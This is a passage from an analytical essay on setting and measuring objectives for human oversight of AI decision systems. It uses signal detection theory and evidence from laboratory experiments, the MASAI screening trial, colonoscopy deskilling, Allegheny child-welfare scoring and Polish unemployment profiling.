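"Catch most errors" and "catch 90% of errors" are therefore both incomplete objectives. To catch 90%, the bank's overseer would have to reverse about 4,050 correct decisions, which is optimal only if a miss is about 109 times as bad as a false alarm. The bank may believe that, but a manager who chose 90% because it sounded responsible probably never considered the ratio.

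A target hit rate can also become outdated when the software changes. Suppose the bank does consider a miss 49 times as bad, and an update reduces the share of wrong decisions from 2% to 0.2%. If the overseer's sensitivity stays the same, the optimal hit rate falls from 77% to about 21%. An overseer who still aimed for 77% would keep reversing more than 2,200 correct decisions to catch about 15 errors. The 49-to-1 ratio would still hold after the update, so the bank could use it to calculate a new target.

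The ratio also depends on what happens after a rejection. If the bank sent rejected decisions to a second officer who always got them right, false alarms would waste time but produce no wrong decisions. With the midway criterion, the second officer would review about 2,375 cases. At ten minutes each, that is almost 400 hours of work to correct 155 errors. Some banks would consider this worthwhile, and it might be easier than finding a more sensitive overseer.

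Overseers who can't catch every error have to stop somewhere, and wherever they stop, they accept some number of false alarms to catch one more error. This is true even if, as a lawyer might object, nobody should put a value on a fundamental right, and a wrongful refusal because of someone's origin can't be expressed as a number of inconvenienced customers. Stating the number of false alarms they accept doesn't make it lawful, though, and the law may require a stricter standard than the organisation would choose for itself.

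The cost of a miss also varies from case to case. Lynn and colleagues use the example of someone who decides each morning whether to cycle or drive to work, and for whom heavy rain is much worse to be caught in than light rain. Averaging the best criteria for heavy and light rain doesn't give the best criterion for average rain. Suppose half of the bank's errors are minor, with a cost ratio of 1, and half are severe, with a ratio of 97. If the overseer can't tell which is which, the average ratio of 49 applies, and the optimal hit rate is 77%. Averaging the best criteria for the two kinds of error would instead give a hit rate of about 37%. The bank should average the costs before setting a threshold, or set separate thresholds if the overseer can recognise severe cases.

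### How many errors it takes to demonstrate a hit rate

Once an organisation has chosen a threshold, it needs evidence that the overseer meets it. Suppose the threshold is a hit rate of 90%. An overseer whose true hit rate is exactly 90% would catch $n$ independent errors in a row with probability $0.9^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 29$ (about 4.7%). An overseer who catches 29 out of 29 has therefore demonstrated a hit rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

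At a base rate of 2%, about 1,450 live outputs contain 29 errors on average. The recruiter who reads 400 CVs a day would get through them in less than four working days. If only 1 output in 10,000 is wrong, the same recruiter would have to read about 290,000 outputs to see 29 errors on average, which would take 725 working days, or about three years. In that time, the vendor would probably update the software several times, and the recruiter might leave.

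Even 29 errors are too few to test an overseer fairly. An overseer with a true hit rate of 95% would catch all 29 only about 23% of the time, and one with a rate of 99% only about 75% of the time. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that an overseer's true hit rate is below 90%. The organisation could allow one miss, but it would then need 46 errors for the same confidence.

An overseer who rejects everything also catches 29 out of 29, so the test has to measure false alarms too. Correct outputs are usually plentiful, and an overseer who accepts 59 out of 59 demonstrates a false alarm rate of at most 5% with the same confidence.

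Finding out which outputs were wrong may be the greater expense. To count misses, somebody has to check the outputs that the overseer accepted, which means establishing the right answer for most of the 1,450 cases. Answers reliable enough for this are scarce, as *using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) points out, and in healthcare they often come from costly expert panels. An organisation can avoid much of this work with seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs that it places in the overseer's workload.

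### Why unfairness is harder to detect

All these calculations assume that each output is either right or wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker explain that somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before an output can be classed as unfair. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that fairness has multiple definitions that can't all be satisfied at once.

Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people apply to the haulage company, and 60 of the older and 30 of the younger applicants hold the right licence. The software invites exactly those 90 people. If fairness means that everyone with a licence has the same chance of an interview, the recruiter has no errors to find. If it means inviting the same share of each age group, the software should have invited 45 from each, replacing 15 older applicants who have a licence with 15 younger ones who would need training. The base rate of errors is therefore 0% under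 the first definition and 15% (30 of the 200 outputs) under the second.

Under the second definition, the company invited fifteen too many older applicants, but they could be any fifteen of the 60. No individual invitation is an error, so the overseer can't have a hit rate for individual applicants. The licence example is also unusually simple because anyone can check who has a licence. If "qualified" meant "likely to be a careful driver", the company would again lack a ground truth for rejected applicants, and the past ratings it might use instead could be biased.

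Unfairness that shows only when comparing whole groups takes a lot of data to detect. If the software invites 40% of one group and 30% of another, the company needs roughly 350 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional test at the 5% significance level. A small haulage company might not get that many applicants in a year.

We could apply signal detection theory to whole months of decisions, but testing the auditor would take too long. The auditor would reject a month when the gap between groups looked too large, and the company could calculate the hit rate as before. Demonstrating a hit rate of 90% would again take 29 errors, and each error would now be an unfair month. Even if the software were unfair every month, the test would take almost two and a half years, and nobody should let an unfair system run that long to measure its auditor.

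Software may help with individual cases. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts people to potentially unfair outputs. At a minimum, an alert prompts the overseer to check an output, and with experience the overseer might learn to predict when the system will be unfair. Whether the alerts raise sensitivity depends on how well they track the chosen standard of fairness. If they are mostly noise, the overseer may become more suspicious of every output, which shifts the criterion without changing $d'$. Langer, Lazar and Baum question whether a fairness monitor has succeeded if it detects only one type of violation.

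### Where the model's assumptions fail

The simple model assumes two normal curves of equal width, and this assumption matters most when the criterion is strict. The equal-cost optimum of catching 6 or 7 errors depends on the far ends of the curves, where a small change in shape makes a large difference. Real errors may include a few absurd ones, such as a loan refused because someone typed the applicant's income in the wrong field, so wrong decisions may vary more than correct ones in how suspicious they look. If they varied one and a half times as much, the optimal overseer would catch about 28 errors and reverse about 9 correct decisions. The general lesson about cost ratios would still hold, but the bank shouldn't base its oversight staffing on the exact number.

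Errors are also often correlated. Software that misreads one CV template will misread every CV that uses it, and a recruiter who doesn't know about the fault may miss all of these errors. If errors came in groups of five that the recruiter always caught or missed together, demonstrating a 90% hit rate would take 29 groups, or 145 errors. At a base rate of 2%, that would require about 7,250 outputs. The overseer's mistakes can correlate with the software's too. A blurred scan misleads both the tool and the radiologist, so a test that uses clear scans with obvious errors will overstate the radiologist's sensitivity.

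The model also treats sensitivity and the criterion as fixed, but people who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which most images appear for 0.8 seconds, and people have to spot the roughly one in ten that appear for 1.12 seconds. Their detection rate drops within three minutes. Overseeing loan decisions is a very different task, so detection may decline at a different speed.

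Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that a falling hit rate has two possible causes. Suppose a recruiter's hit rate falls from 77% in the morning to 60% in the afternoon. If the false alarm rate rises from 23% to 40%, the recruiter has become worse at telling good and bad cases apart ($d'$ has fallen from 1.5 to about 0.5) and probably needs a break or a shorter shift. If the false alarm rate instead falls to 11%, $d'$ is still about 1.5 and the recruiter has just become more reluctant to reject anything, which clearer instructions might fix. When false alarms are close to zero from the start, they can't fall much further, so the two causes are very hard to tell apart.

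People also change their criterion as they get feedback. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) models a criterion that moves after each decision according to the reward. An organisation that praises overseers for every error they catch, but never tells them about false alarms, could push them towards rejecting too much.

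Telling overseers how bad misses are relative to false alarms may not be enough either. According to Koß and colleagues, people in experiments with unequal rewards don't move their criterion far enough. They come closer to the optimum when the base rate changes, but often still fall short. Suppose the bank tells its overseer that misses and false alarms are equally bad, and the overseer moves the criterion only halfway from the midpoint to the optimum. The overseer would catch about 58 errors and reverse about 199 correct decisions, so the bank would end up with 341 wrong decisions instead of 200.

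## Controlled experiments on which objectives overseers can meet

The calculations for the bank assumed an overseer with a $d'$ of 1.5. Experiments can measure $d'$ instead, because the researchers plant the wrong outputs and know the right answer to every case. In most of these experiments, a system gives advice and a person then decides. This design is a good test of error detection and synergy, the two harder aims that Gaube and colleagues describe, but a poor test of handover.

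### Synergy

To test for synergy, researchers have to measure the person alone, the system alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured all three. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

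The first figure measures how much the system helps the overseer. An organisation that has already decided to use a system should care mostly about the second figure, which measures what the overseer adds.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI ($g = -0.54$). One experiment in the dataset produced both results with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so for every 100 reviews they changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per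 100 photographs (63%).

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. As a simple first check before adopting synergy as its objective, the haulage company could therefore have its recruiter and the software assess the same CVs separately. If the software does clearly better, the objective looks unpromising. But results varied enormously between experiments, so an overseer with information that the system lacks, such as the claimant's own account in the benefits case, might still improve decisions.

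On decision tasks, where people choose from fixed options, the human and AI together also did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.27$). On tasks where people create something, such as a text or an image, the combination seemed to do slightly better ($g = 0.19$), but that gain could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 effect sizes. The result for decision tasks is the relevant one for most oversight, because accepting or rejecting an output is a decision task.

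All of this research predates most workplace use of language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to search for new experiments on generative AI, screen them and extract the results. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier dataset. Again, people with AI do better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g = -0.35$). The confidence intervals of the two meta-analyses overlap, so we can't conclude that combinations of people and AI have got worse.

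The new figure calls for caution because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process and included only peer-reviewed work, which will tend to involve older models. Also, only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that measured the AI alone. The rest, over 90%, can't show an employer whether adding a person to the system makes its results better or worse.

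Even a well-measured loss of synergy isn't enough to decide whether to have an overseer, because misses may be much worse than false alarms, and a single effect size doesn't show the rate of each.

### Error detection

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested how well physicians notice wrong diagnostic advice. The researchers recruited 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians in the United States and Canada. Each physician saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told half the participants that an AI system had produced them.

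Both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong. Of the radiologists, 28% gave the right diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, 28% in neither and the rest in one. The radiologists were right in about 50% of these cases and the other physicians in about 38%. A hospital that wants its radiologists to find 90% of a tool's errors is asking for far more than this group achieved.

Labeling advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to radiologists' accuracy. They rated the advice as worse when they believed it came from an AI, but followed it about as often. A hospital therefore can't assume that radiologists who say in a survey that they distrust the tool will follow its advice less often.

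The researchers call physicians "susceptible" if they misjudged both cases in which the advice was wrong, and treat the variation between individuals as a finding. Two cases are too few to show that individuals differ. If every radiologist had exactly a 50% chance on each case, we would expect 25% to get both right and 25% to get both wrong, which is close to what happened. The researchers also found no personal characteristic that predicted susceptibility. A hospital that chose its overseers with a test this short would be choosing largely by luck.

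A later X-ray experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave physicians only correct advice. They were most accurate when an AI's advice came with a mark on the image, and the non-specialists gained the most. This is useful evidence about assistance but not about oversight, because a physician who accepted all the advice would have scored 100%.

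*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative experiments for the haulage company. Across five online experiments, 1,403 students and human resources employees played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. Each reviewed 16 two-page CVs, half of which met the criteria. A control group worked without advice, while the others saw the result of a supposed prescreening, which was wrong for a quarter of the CVs.

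Every applicant was either suitable or unsuitable, so we can read the hit rate and the false alarm rate directly from the results.

| Experiment | Correct decisions without advice | Wrong advice overruled (hit rate) | Correct advice overruled (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, students | 68% | 58% | 27% |
| 1b, human resources employees | 68% | 56% | 29% |
| 2a, some advice explained with heatmaps | 71% | 61% | 22% |
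| 2b, as 2a with a different time limit | 73% | 62% | 23% |
| 2c, some advice explained with charts | 72% | 63% | 23% |

These rates correspond to a $d'$ between 0.7 and 1.1, less than the 1.5 assumed for the bank. With a $d'$ of 1, a recruiter who wanted to catch 90% of wrong rankings would also have to overrule about 61% of the correct ones. The professionals did no better than the students, so hiring people with a relevant job title may not help much.

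Always following the AI's advice would have given 75% correct decisions. Participants who received the advice did worse in all five experiments, by between half a percentage point and almost eight points. The shortfall is too small to mean much in some conditions, but the average participant never outperformed the software.

A heatmap of the words behind the advice, or a chart of how well the applicant met each criterion, raised overall accuracy by less than two percentage points compared with unexplained advice. Neither reduced over-reliance on wrong advice. The 2024 meta-analysis also found no significant effect of explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues find that people improve more on their unaided performance when AI advice comes with an explanation, but that comparison combines correct and incorrect advice. Explanations may help recruiters use correct rankings without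 helping them spot wrong ones, which would reconcile most of these results.

In the first hiring experiment, participants who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as those who followed correct advice did. Asking recruiters how reliable the rankings seem would therefore not reveal the errors they failed to catch.

### When the system is nearly always right

Much of the older research on automation is about people following faulty systems. Reliable systems create the opposite problem, in which people overrule correct outputs. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* calls this *verschlimmbessern*, German for making something worse by trying to improve it. The article draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey about why highly reliable decision aids often lead to suboptimal performance. The article lists baggage screening,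 face matching and radiology among the tasks where people with an AI did worse than the AI alone.

The article offers three explanations. People want to contribute something, especially if they are legally responsible for the result. They underestimate how good the system is. And they trust human judgment more than a machine's.

People can underestimate how reliable a system is. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022), participants estimated the number of malignant cells in simulated X-ray scans with the help of recommendations that were right either 90% or 100% of the time. On average, they put the recommendations' reliability at 77%.

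A gap of this size can make an overseer harmful. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and the overseer has a $d'$ of 1.5 and treats both kinds of error as equally bad. An overseer who knows the true error rate and sets the best criterion for it reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to about 88. An equally skilled overseer who believes that 23% of the outputs are wrong rejects more of them and ends up with about 106 wrong decisions, which is worse than accepting every output without review.

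Telling overseers how reliable the system is may not be a sufficient remedy. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, gave 36 people a fraud detection task and a system that highlighted important information. Some heard that the system was 100% reliable, others 90% or 80%, and the rest got no figure. Only those who believed the system was perfect followed it systematically. With about nine people in each group, the study is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

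An oversight objective could more directly address overseers' wish to contribute. If leaving a correct output alone counts as a success, an overseer who intervenes twice in a month need not feel idle. A target for the number of overrides would give that overseer reason to feel idle.

### Fairness

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) ran an early experiment on whether people make an algorithm's decisions fairer. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to make predictions about defendants who might be released before trial. Some workers saw a machine learning model's risk assessment for each defendant. All could earn money by reporting their true predictions.

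Green and Chen looked particularly at how people responded to the risk assessment depending on the defendant's race. They extended the research to lending in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, also from 2019. According to the summary of a NeurIPS talk on these experiments, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, seeing the risk assessment added bias to people's decisions and made them more averse to risk. A court that buys a risk score to inform its judges might also unintentionally change how much risk they will accept. Results like these later informed Green's case against relying on human oversight in government.

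The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight by professionals rather than Mechanical Turk workers, using 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had them make hiring or lending decisions with advice from one of two AI systems, a generic one that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight didn't prevent the generic system's discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research group, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient and may perpetuate discrimination.

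If overseers followed both systems equally often, that would be weak evidence by itself. They could catch many of the discriminatory recommendations and still follow both systems at similar overall rates if the systems agreed about most applicants. The stronger finding is that discrimination remained in the final decisions, as we would expect if each professional saw only one application at a time.

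Changing the system worked better than changing the overseer, but the fair AI reduced only gender bias, not nationality bias. An employer could therefore make the vendor responsible for measured gaps between groups and ask the recruiter to look for faults visible in a single file, such as a badly read foreign certificate.

The professionals in the experiment made choices that reflected their own preferences about as much with the AI as without it. They kept their influence over the decisions, but the decisions were still discriminatory. An organisation that justifies oversight as a way to protect human autonomy therefore can't assume that oversight will also make decisions fair.

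### Handover

Almost none of this evidence applies to the driver who has to take the wheel within ten seconds. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, whereas the driver has to resume a task and gets no advice to judge.

Researchers usually study handover in a driving simulator. The car drives itself while the driver reads or uses a phone. It then signals the driver to take over, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to steer or brake. This is easy to measure and needs no expert panel to establish ground truth, so handover is the most testable of the three aims.

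It is also easy to draw the wrong conclusion from it. A meta-analysis of takeover times will mainly report averages, while a safety objective depends on the slowest drivers. Suppose half of all drivers respond within 3 seconds, and their times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. With a moderate spread, about 1 driver in 770 still hasn't responded after 10 seconds. If the spread is half as large again, it is about 1 in 45. The typical driver takes 3 seconds in both cases. (These are invented figures. They correspond to standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.6 on the logarithmic scale.)

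A driver can take over quickly and still drive unsafely, so a useful handover objective would set what share of drivers must regain control within the time limit and a standard for how they drive afterwards, such as staying in the lane. The hospital could test its own handover objective by switching off the scanning tool without notice on a quiet day and recording how long the radiologists take to organise unaided reading and how many bleeds they then find.

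### Whether a different instruction changes performance

In all the experiments so far, researchers varied the advice, its label or its explanation. To find out whether setting an objective helps, they need to vary what they tell the overseer to do. Kunar and Watson (2023) did something close to this in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. They trained people without medical experience to find masses in mammograms with the help of software that drew a red box around suspicious areas.

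In the first experiment, 40 participants each searched 400 images, half of which contained a mass. The researchers told one group that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and warned the other that the boxes are likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The warning had no effect. Both groups missed more masses when the box was in the wrong place, and reported more masses that weren't there when a box appeared on a healthy image.

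The second experiment used much blunter instructions. One group of 20 read a request to use the computer-aided detection (CAD) boxes. The other group of 20 read that people often rely on the boxes incorrectly, followed by "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The group told to ignore the boxes made fewer errors of both kinds when the boxes were wrong, and missed no more cancers than the other group when the boxes were right.

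When the boxes were misleading, the warned group's $d'$ was clearly higher, while its criterion was about the same. The warning seems to have made people search the images better, which is encouraging because it could easily have made them more suspicious of everything instead. The evidence that $d'$ improved was strong, but the evidence for fewer misses and for fewer false alarms, taken separately, was weak.

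The third experiment made cancers rarer, with 100 among 1,000 images. The strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. That is a problem for the hospital in the first section, whose priority was catching bleeds that the tool overlooks. People miss far more targets when targets are rare, and Kunar and Watson note that this tendency has persisted despite a wide range of attempts to reduce it.

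The numbers of boxes help to explain the difference. In the second experiment, 60 of the 105 boxes surrounded a cancer. In the third, only 60 of 305 did, so about four out of five boxes were wrong, and ignoring them would have been a sensible way to avoid false alarms. But the boxes also surrounded 60 of the 100 cancers, and few designers would want overseers to completely ignore a tool that marked that many.

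No group received neutral instructions, so part of the difference may come from people who read the favourable message and relied on the boxes too much. That would matter in practice, because a vendor's training course is more likely to resemble the favourable message than the warning.

Small changes in the tool's message can have a similar effect. In *The message matters*, a later set of mammogram experiments, the software displayed a verdict beside the image. People relied on the verdict too much in every version, but more so when it appeared on every image rather than only some, and when it labelled a cancer "present" rather than likely. Delaying the tool's output can also help. Kunar and Watson cite earlier work by Kunar in which people missed fewer cancers if they searched the image before the boxes appeared. The haulage company could copy this by hiding the ranking until the recruiter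 has read the CV.

None of these instructions was a complete oversight objective. "Ignore the cues" specifies an action, but not a target level or how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Green and Chen's payments don't make up for this, because people earned them with or without the risk assessment, so the experiment can't show what difference the money made.

A direct test would randomly assign overseers to two groups. One would be told only to review the outputs carefully. The other would be told what share of the outputs are wrong and that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and would earn points on that basis. If setting an objective works, the second group's criterion should end up closer to the optimum. The research on unequal rewards in the previous section suggests that it would probably move in the right direction but not far enough. Including a few faults that the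 objective doesn't mention could also show whether the objective makes people less likely to notice them.

### How far laboratory results carry over

The largest difference between these experiments and real oversight is the error rate. A quarter of the advice was wrong in both the physicians' experiment and the hiring experiments, compared with 2% for the bank's overseer. Researchers have good reason to inflate the rate, because a realistic one would require thousands of cases per participant. But Kunar and Watson's results changed when cancers went from half of the images to a tenth, and many deployed systems make errors in far fewer than a tenth of cases. Hit rates in the laboratory are therefore probably higher than overseers would achieve with systems that rarely fail.

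Sessions are also short. A participant who reads 16 CVs has no time to get bored, learn how the software tends to behave or lose a skill through lack of practice. The haulage company's recruiter reads 400 a day. Some of these effects could help the overseer, since after a few months a recruiter may know which CV templates the software misreads.

The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict. Nobody suffers if a participant overlooks a fracture in an online questionnaire, so real physicians may look more carefully. Kunar and Watson's participants had 10 seconds per image in the second experiment but answered in less than two on average, which suggests that they weren't trying hard to find every cancer. But physicians may also have less time. And if people overrule good advice partly because they feel responsible for the result, real responsibility could lead them to overrule more of it.

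Participants usually know less than an overseer would at work. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a July 2026 paper that found physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions, acknowledges this limit in its experiments. Clinicians normally consider the patient's history and other illnesses, and choose among more than two treatments. The physicians also didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI, and may have assumed it made no errors. An overseer with a second source of information could do much better, especially if the AI's mistake contradicts something in the patient's history.

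Because these differences affect the hit rate in opposite directions, the hospital can't predict its own rate by adjusting the radiologists' 50% by a standard amount. The experiments are more useful for judging whether a proposed figure is plausible. A hospital that expects its radiologists to catch 90% of a tool's errors at a low false alarm rate expects much more than participants achieved in any of these experiments, and it should be able to explain what its radiologists will have that the participants lacked.

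## Records and investigations of systems in use

Studying deployed systems avoids the inflated error rates, short sessions and low stakes of laboratory experiments, but often nobody knows which of the systems' outputs were wrong. How much we can learn from them therefore depends largely on whether somebody decided beforehand what to measure.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could reduce radiologists' work in breast screening without missing more cancers. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the trial's procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.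 At scores of 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first looked at the images without the marks. The researchers told radiologists to call back the 1% of cases with the highest risk, except obvious false positives.

The researchers set two thresholds in advance. At an interim safety check after 80,000 women had joined, screening had to have detected more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group. The main endpoint was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. This rate could be at most 20% higher in the AI-supported group than in the control group. Lång and colleagues chose this margin by weighing interval cancers against reading workload. At the control group's eventual rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 extra interval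 cancers per 100,000 women.

This is close to a complete oversight objective because it has a risk, a level and detailed instructions for the radiologists. Researchers funded by the Swedish government and cancer organisations set it, so the software's vendor didn't choose what counted as good enough.

The safety threshold turned out to be lenient, because radiologists using the software could have found two fifths fewer cancers than the control group and still passed. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the control group, and did 44% fewer readings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the difference in detection wasn't yet statistically significant.

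*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, reports the final results of the full trial of almost 106,000 women. The AI-supported group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.2, so the new procedure passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that the procedure reduces interval cancers. Screening did catch a larger share of cancers with the software (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

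The news report *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) leads with a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers. That figure comes from a comparison of 75 cases with 89, which Gommers and colleagues present as purely descriptive. Readers can distinguish the figure from the claim the trial was designed to test only because the researchers had committed to an endpoint.

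The trial is also good evidence of causation. A computer assigned each examination at random after the images had been taken, so the two groups should differ only in how radiologists read them. In the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, by contrast, radiologists could choose whether to use the AI. If they preferred it for mammograms that already looked easy, the groups would differ before anyone read the images, and statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences.

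MASAI doesn't show what the radiologists add to the software, because no group had its mammograms read by software alone. Gaube and colleagues' definition of effective oversight would require such a group. A hospital can cite the trial as evidence that this way of dividing the work is safe, but not that its radiologists catch the software's errors.

The most relevant errors are cancers in examinations that the software scored below 10, since only one radiologist reads those. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the same was true in MASAI, between 24 and 32 of the 244 cancers in the safety analysis were in the single-reader group. To calculate the radiologists' hit rate, the researchers would divide the cancers found in that group by all the cancers in it, including interval cancers diagnosed later. A hospital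 that keeps the software's scores and links them to later diagnoses could calculate the same rate.

The hospital would also need similar staff to expect similar results. Sixteen radiologists at one Swedish unit read all the images, and 14 of them had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Only those with more than two years' experience could read images without a second reader.

### Colonoscopy without the software

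MASAI measured performance while the software was running. For handover, the hospital also needs to know how well its doctors work with the software off, and a study from Poland suggests that this can change quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four centres that had introduced software to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors involved had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

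The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

European guidelines already set an objective for this profession's own work, a detection rate of at least 25% in patients aged 50 and over. The patients in this study don't exactly match that group, but the fall is large enough to take a centre from above such a threshold to below it. A centre that checked its doctors' unaided performance only at launch would have missed the change.

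Whether the doctors lost skill is less certain. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI over the period, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. For example, the centres got busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, counting those with AI. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than their unaided rate before the software came. If lost skill were the only cause, we would expect doctors with AI to do at least as well as they did alone before. The patients or the workload had probably changed too. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for how tired the doctors were.

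MASAI's design could have hidden such an effect. Before each reading session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI-supported group or the control group, so the same radiologists read for both. If working with the software had weakened their unaided reading, the control group's results would have been worse, making the software look better. A trial that randomly assigned whole hospitals to use AI or not could measure this loss, although it would need many hospitals.

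A hospital that relies on its doctors to take over when software fails can schedule practice sessions without it and track the results. Some patients would go without the software's help during those sessions, so the hospital has to decide how much practice is justified.

### Child-welfare calls with the wrong scores

Researchers can seldom study how overseers react to wrong outputs in real work, because they rarely know which outputs were wrong. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made such a study possible. When someone calls the county to report that a child may be in danger, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016, software has shown the screener a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county will later remove the child from home. An investigation is the default for the highest scores, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

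For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs and so showed some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those the software should have shown. Screeners changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

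This is some of the best evidence that overseers can detect errors in real work, and it is more encouraging than most of the laboratory results. The screeners probably caught errors because they heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so a low score for a family with a worrying history would have looked odd. The recruiters in the hiring experiments had only the CV that the software had already assessed.

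In this study, a score is "wrong" only if it differs from the one the same software would have produced with correct inputs. If the software underestimates the risk for a certain type of family even with correct inputs, that score still counts as right, so the study doesn't show whether screeners notice errors built into the model, including unfair ones. Screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they could still have followed many of them. Because the fault wasn't a planned experiment, the comparison also assumes that the affected calls were otherwise similar to the rest once the researchers had allowed for known differences.

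The county had specified who may overrule a score and who has to approve the override, but it had not set a level that this oversight should reach. De-Arteaga and colleagues could still learn from the records because the county had kept the data needed to recalculate the scores.

### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

Polish labour offices had a similar arrangement, but their records were very different. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based largely on their answers in an interview. The profile determined which kinds of help an office could offer. People in the third profile, whom the system rated furthest from employment, could get the least. The clerk who conducted the interview could change the profile.

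*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), written for the Polish civil liberties group Panoptykon Foundation, investigates the system. Clerks changed the software's profile in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. According to accounts of the system, they had little time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the computer was objective.

It is tempting to conclude from the number alone that the oversight failed. Whether it did depends on how often the software was wrong. With the base rate $p$, hit rate $H$ and false alarm rate $F$ from signal detection theory, the override rate is

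$$R = pH + (1-p)F$$

An override rate thus includes both errors caught and correct outputs spoiled, and nobody can separate the two from $R$ alone. If half a percent of the profiles were wrong, clerks with an override rate of 1% could have corrected all of them, or could have overridden only correct profiles.

The rate is more informative with an independent estimate of $p$. The hit rate can be at most $R/p$, because false alarms can't be negative. If 20% of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who changed 1% of them caught at most 5% of the errors. If we know the system's error rate, an override rate can therefore prove that oversight is failing, but it can't prove that oversight is succeeding, because the hit rate could be zero unless there are too many overrides for false alarms alone to explain.

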